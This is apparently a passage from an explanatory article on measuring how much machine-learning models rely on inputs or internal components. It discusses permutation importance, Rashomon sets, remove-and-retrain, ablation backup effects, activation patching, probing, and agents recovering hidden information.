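$$\text{MR}(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)},\qquad e_{\text{switch}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,L\big\{f,\,(Y^{(b)},X_1^{(a)},X_2^{(b)})\big\}$$

The denominator is the ordinary expected loss. The numerator is the expected loss when X₁ comes from one case, a, and everything else comes from an unrelated case, b. A value of 1 means scrambling X₁ does not change the loss, and a value of 2 means scrambling it doubles the loss. Model A's reliance on X₁ is 21, and model B's is 1.

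Fisher and colleagues call the retraining comparison *algorithm reliance*, because the two models in it share only a training method.

They then ask how much reliance can vary among models that predict about equally well. They call the set of such models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. It contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is within ε of a reference model's:

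$$R_\varepsilon=\big\{f:\ e_{\text{orig}}(f)-e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon\big\},\qquad \text{MCR}=\Big[\min_{R_\varepsilon}\text{MR},\ \max_{R_\varepsilon}\text{MR}\Big]$$

*Model class reliance* (MCR) is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set. For the thermometers, if we accept every linear model with a loss of at most 0.102, reliance on x₁ ranges from 1 to about 79. Model B has the lowest reliance, and model D, which predicts 2x₁ − x₂, has the highest. If the lower end were far above 1, every good model would have to rely on x₁. If the upper end were close to 1, we could drop x₁ from any of these models with little increase in loss.

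The range can also provide evidence about a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, by fitting models that predict the score from public criminal records. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate models relies on these factors as much as COMPAS does. They left open how to compute the range for neural networks.

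### Inputs that never occur

On real readings, the predictions of models A and D typically differ by only about 0.04. But shuffling x₁ pairs hot readings with cold ones, which the two thermometers never do. The models behave very differently on those pairs, so model D's measured reliance on x₁ is nearly four times model A's.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, object to shuffling because it creates unrealistic combinations of inputs. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of retired children. The model then has to *extrapolate*, which means predicting for cases far from any in its training data.

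To show what goes wrong, Hooker and Mentch trained *random forests*, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that it groups with the new one. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. Among the training cases, the forests' predictions depended mainly on x₁. But no training cases were close to a new case with a high x₁ and a low x₂, so some trees grouped it with cases that had a similar x₁, and others with cases that had a similar x₂. Shuffling x₂ created such cases, so it changed the predictions and made a useless input look important. Neural networks' predictions for these cases instead varied a lot between training runs.

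In a larger simulation, five of ten inputs had the same true weight. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, shuffling ranked them above the other three for both forests and neural networks, and often above an input with a larger weight. For linear models, the order was still right. On real records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it in a trained forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The new forest presumably got much of the same information from other inputs, such as the season.

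Despite these results, shuffling can still show whether a model uses an input, though the size of the effect is much harder to interpret. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change in a model's predictions under shuffling is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the input. A positive value therefore shows that the model responds to the input, though perhaps only for combinations of input values that never occur.

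Borgonovo and colleagues propose a gentler shuffle. They convert each input to a normal scale by rank, predict the input being tested from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes how the inputs depend on one another. For model A, though, this method would again give a loss of about 0.104 and miss the model's reliance on the first thermometer.

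To assess correlated inputs most reliably, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling them in pairs and then training a new model. This would show that the two thermometers matter jointly, but not which one model A uses. We could find that out by changing one thermometer's reading by an amount the two sometimes differ by, and checking whether model A's prediction changes accordingly.

### An input that matters only beside another

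An input can be useful even if it has no correlation with the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a blood test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast against their doctor's advice. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is unrelated to having diabetes, so C alone predicts nothing. But suppose the glucose reading is 130. If C is 60, we would expect 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and the probability of diabetes is about 21%. If C is 100, the expected values are 125 and 165, and the probability falls to about 0.04%. The large breakfast already explains the high reading.

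A model trained with C will therefore predict better than one trained without it, and will respond when C changes. Both tests would correctly show that C matters, but they would not show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe show that *Shapley values*, a common measure of importance, can lead to this mistake. An input's Shapley value averages the change in a prediction when that input is added to each possible set of the other inputs. In this example, Shapley values link a high carbohydrate intake to a lower probability of diabetes. Martin and Haufe's causal version gives C no importance, which is correct for the disease but would be misleading as a description of the model, which does use C.

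### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, by Sara Hooker and colleagues, introduces *remove-and-retrain*, a procedure that uses retraining to avoid testing a network on kinds of pictures it hasn't seen. It evaluates *attribution maps*, which rank pixels by how much they supposedly matter to a trained classifier. The experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture with an average colour, then trains a new network on the altered pictures. The more accuracy falls, the better the map is supposed to be.

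Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show why retraining is needed. The original network classified 76.68% of complete pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the necessary information. The new networks had learned to work from those pixels, so their accuracy doesn't show that the original network could do without the rest.

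*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes remove-and-retrain as one of the more defensible tests of attribution maps. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) raises the usual objection that results from a retrained network may not hold for the original.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. Two inputs are independent coin flips, and the label always equals the first. An accurate map marks the input that the model relies on, which is equally likely to be either one. When it marks the second input, the procedure removes that input, and a new model can still learn the label from the first. A fake map always marks the first input, whatever the model does, so the new model can never learn the label. The fake map therefore gets the better score although it contains no information about the model. The procedure favours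 maps that mark inputs informative about the label, which may not be the inputs the model uses.

The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy was 70.99% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% when they formed a single random rectangle, though neither pattern depends on the model. Blurring an attribution map makes the removed areas more compact without adding information about the model, and it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the differences were small.

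*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes the opposite error, which can occur when the outline of the removed area reveals the answer. If an attribution map marks every pixel of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, and the removed pixels look less important than they were.

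### Layers that compensate

A network can also have internal backup routes that take over within a single run, without any change to the weights. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed individual attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, from a language model. They found that another layer often partly compensated for the removal, and called this the *Hydra effect*. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that forces a network to cope with missing parts. They also found late layers that lower the score of the most probable word. These layers could partly offset a removal, because they may lower that word's score by less when an earlier layer contributes less to it.

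For example, suppose a layer normally adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. When an experimenter removes it, a later layer raises its own contribution by 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The 0.5 drop correctly measures the effect of removing the layer, but the layer's normal direct contribution is four times as large. To measure the direct contribution, the experimenter has to remove the layer while holding the later layers at their outputs from the undisturbed run.

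Li and Janson's *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component with the least harmful constant, deals with a different problem. Its measure of importance is

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}}=\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(M(x;\ \text{component}=a),\,y\big)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(M(x),\,y\big)$$

If we treat x₁ as a component of model A, the best constant to replace it with is 0, which raises the loss by 1.0. Shuffling x₁ raises the loss by 2.0, so half of that increase comes from giving the model misleading values of x₁ rather than from removing the true ones.

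But even the best constant can disrupt the rest of a model. In model D, which predicts 2x₁ − x₂, the best constant for x₁ is again 0. The model then predicts −x₂, which means it predicts cold weather on hot days. Its loss is 4.1, compared with 1.1 for always predicting 0. Later layers can also compensate for a constant, as they can for any other replacement, so Δ_opt can be low even if the network normally relies on the component.

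### A part with a larger effect than the whole

If both thermometers rise by 1, model D's prediction rises by 1. If only x₁ rises by 1, the prediction rises by 2. Raising x₁ alone therefore seems to have twice the effect of raising both, because x₂ normally rises too and lowers the prediction by 1.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a similar effect in language models. In *activation patching*, an experimenter runs a model on one sentence but replaces some of its internal values with those from another sentence. A method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns which part of the internal state to copy. In published results, copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state. On one benchmark, the median score for the learned part is two to three times that for the whole state. Many researchers would take the larger effect as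 a sign that DAS had isolated a concept more cleanly.

Let Δ be the difference between the internal states for the two sentences, w the sensitivity of the output to each number in the state, and P the directions that the method copies. For small changes,

$$\underbrace{w^{\top}\Delta}_{\text{whole state}}=\underbrace{w^{\top}PP^{\top}\Delta}_{\text{learned part}}+\underbrace{w^{\top}(I-PP^{\top})\Delta}_{\text{the rest}}$$

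The learned part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state has an opposite effect on the output. In one of their examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has to continue a film review with "terrible" or "great". Just before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the sentence. Copying a single learned direction had 3.0 times that effect, so the rest of the state must have an opposite effect about twice as large as that of the whole state.

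The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours directions that lack this counterweight. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole sentence, most of the excess disappeared in all fourteen models they tested at this last stage.

Inside the network, DAS with the usual objective had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most places, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A backup route could have hidden an effect at those places. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly guarded against this by also copying each place together with one other region of the same layer and counting any effect that place added.

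### Information that a probe can read

Correlation can also make probe results misleading. Model A never receives x₂, but a probe could still use model A's output to predict x₂ and explain 99.8% of the variance in x₂.

Joshi and colleagues use refusals as an example. Suppose a probe can predict from one layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the refusal and the values the probe reads. Changing those values might then have no effect on the refusal.

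In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether the language model BERT uses grammatical properties such as part of speech. For each property, they found the directions from which a linear probe could decode it, erased them, and measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. They also erased the same number of random directions for comparison, because erasing directions can do damage whatever they contain. How well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

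Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, ran a similar check on signs that a model is about to make a mistake. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a model's internal values into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features that predict wrong answers in two Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A classifier using the features at the end of the prompt gave a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right one about 71.5% of the time (chance is 50%).

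After discarding features that mostly tracked the format of the question, such as the letter of the correct option, they set selected features to zero or an average value, or made them stronger. Only about one in 400 of the 41,280 interventions on the text of the questions and answer options changed the answer: 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one, 36 turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 31 replaced one wrong answer with another.

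The selected features had some influence. They shifted the gap between the logits of the right answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features, and they corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. But whether a given feature helped or hurt often depended on the order of the options and the wording of the prompt.

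An earlier method of finding error features moved the logits much more, by 1.76 on average, but did not correct detectably more answers. Most of the features it found were the kind Nourbakhsh and colleagues had discarded.

These results show that a feature can predict errors without providing a reliable way to correct them. They are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the features, because the researchers changed only one at a time. If several features carry the same information, each could look unimportant when tested alone, as either thermometer does in a retraining test. Changing groups of related features together would be a better test.

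### Getting the information back from the world

An agent can also recover lost information by acting. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that carries out long tasks with files, code and web pages, using the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. In one test, the agent had already seen the error message from a failed program. When the message stayed in its history, the agent immediately edited the code in all nine trials. When the researchers hid the message, the agent ran another command in all nine trials and got the same error again.

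Wang and colleagues report no final score for this test. But once the agent sees the message again, it can make the same repair as before, so the final scores might be equal even though hiding the message changed the agent's next action every time. Someone who compared only the scores would conclude that the agent did not use error messages.

The extra work may be the only sign of such a dependence. In another test, the agent had saved its code to disk before the researchers cleared its earlier reasoning. Its score stayed at 0.7587, but its new reasoning grew from 1,289 to 3,222, presumably counted in tokens. In an office task, deleting all earlier reasoning raised the new reasoning from 1,817 to 7,491 and lowered the score from 0.8717 to 0.8146, so the agent made up only part of the loss. These amounts vary a lot, though. When the researchers deleted a random 5% of the reasoning in the office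 task, the agent wrote only 516.

An agent can recover information in this way only if the information is still available. For example, it can see an error message again by rerunning the failed program, but it has no way to reread a one-time code that has expired. To measure how much the agent depends on the error message, an experimenter could hide the message and also prevent the agent from rerunning the program. If the agent then failed to fix the program, its final score would reflect its dependence on the message, which rerunning the program had hidden.
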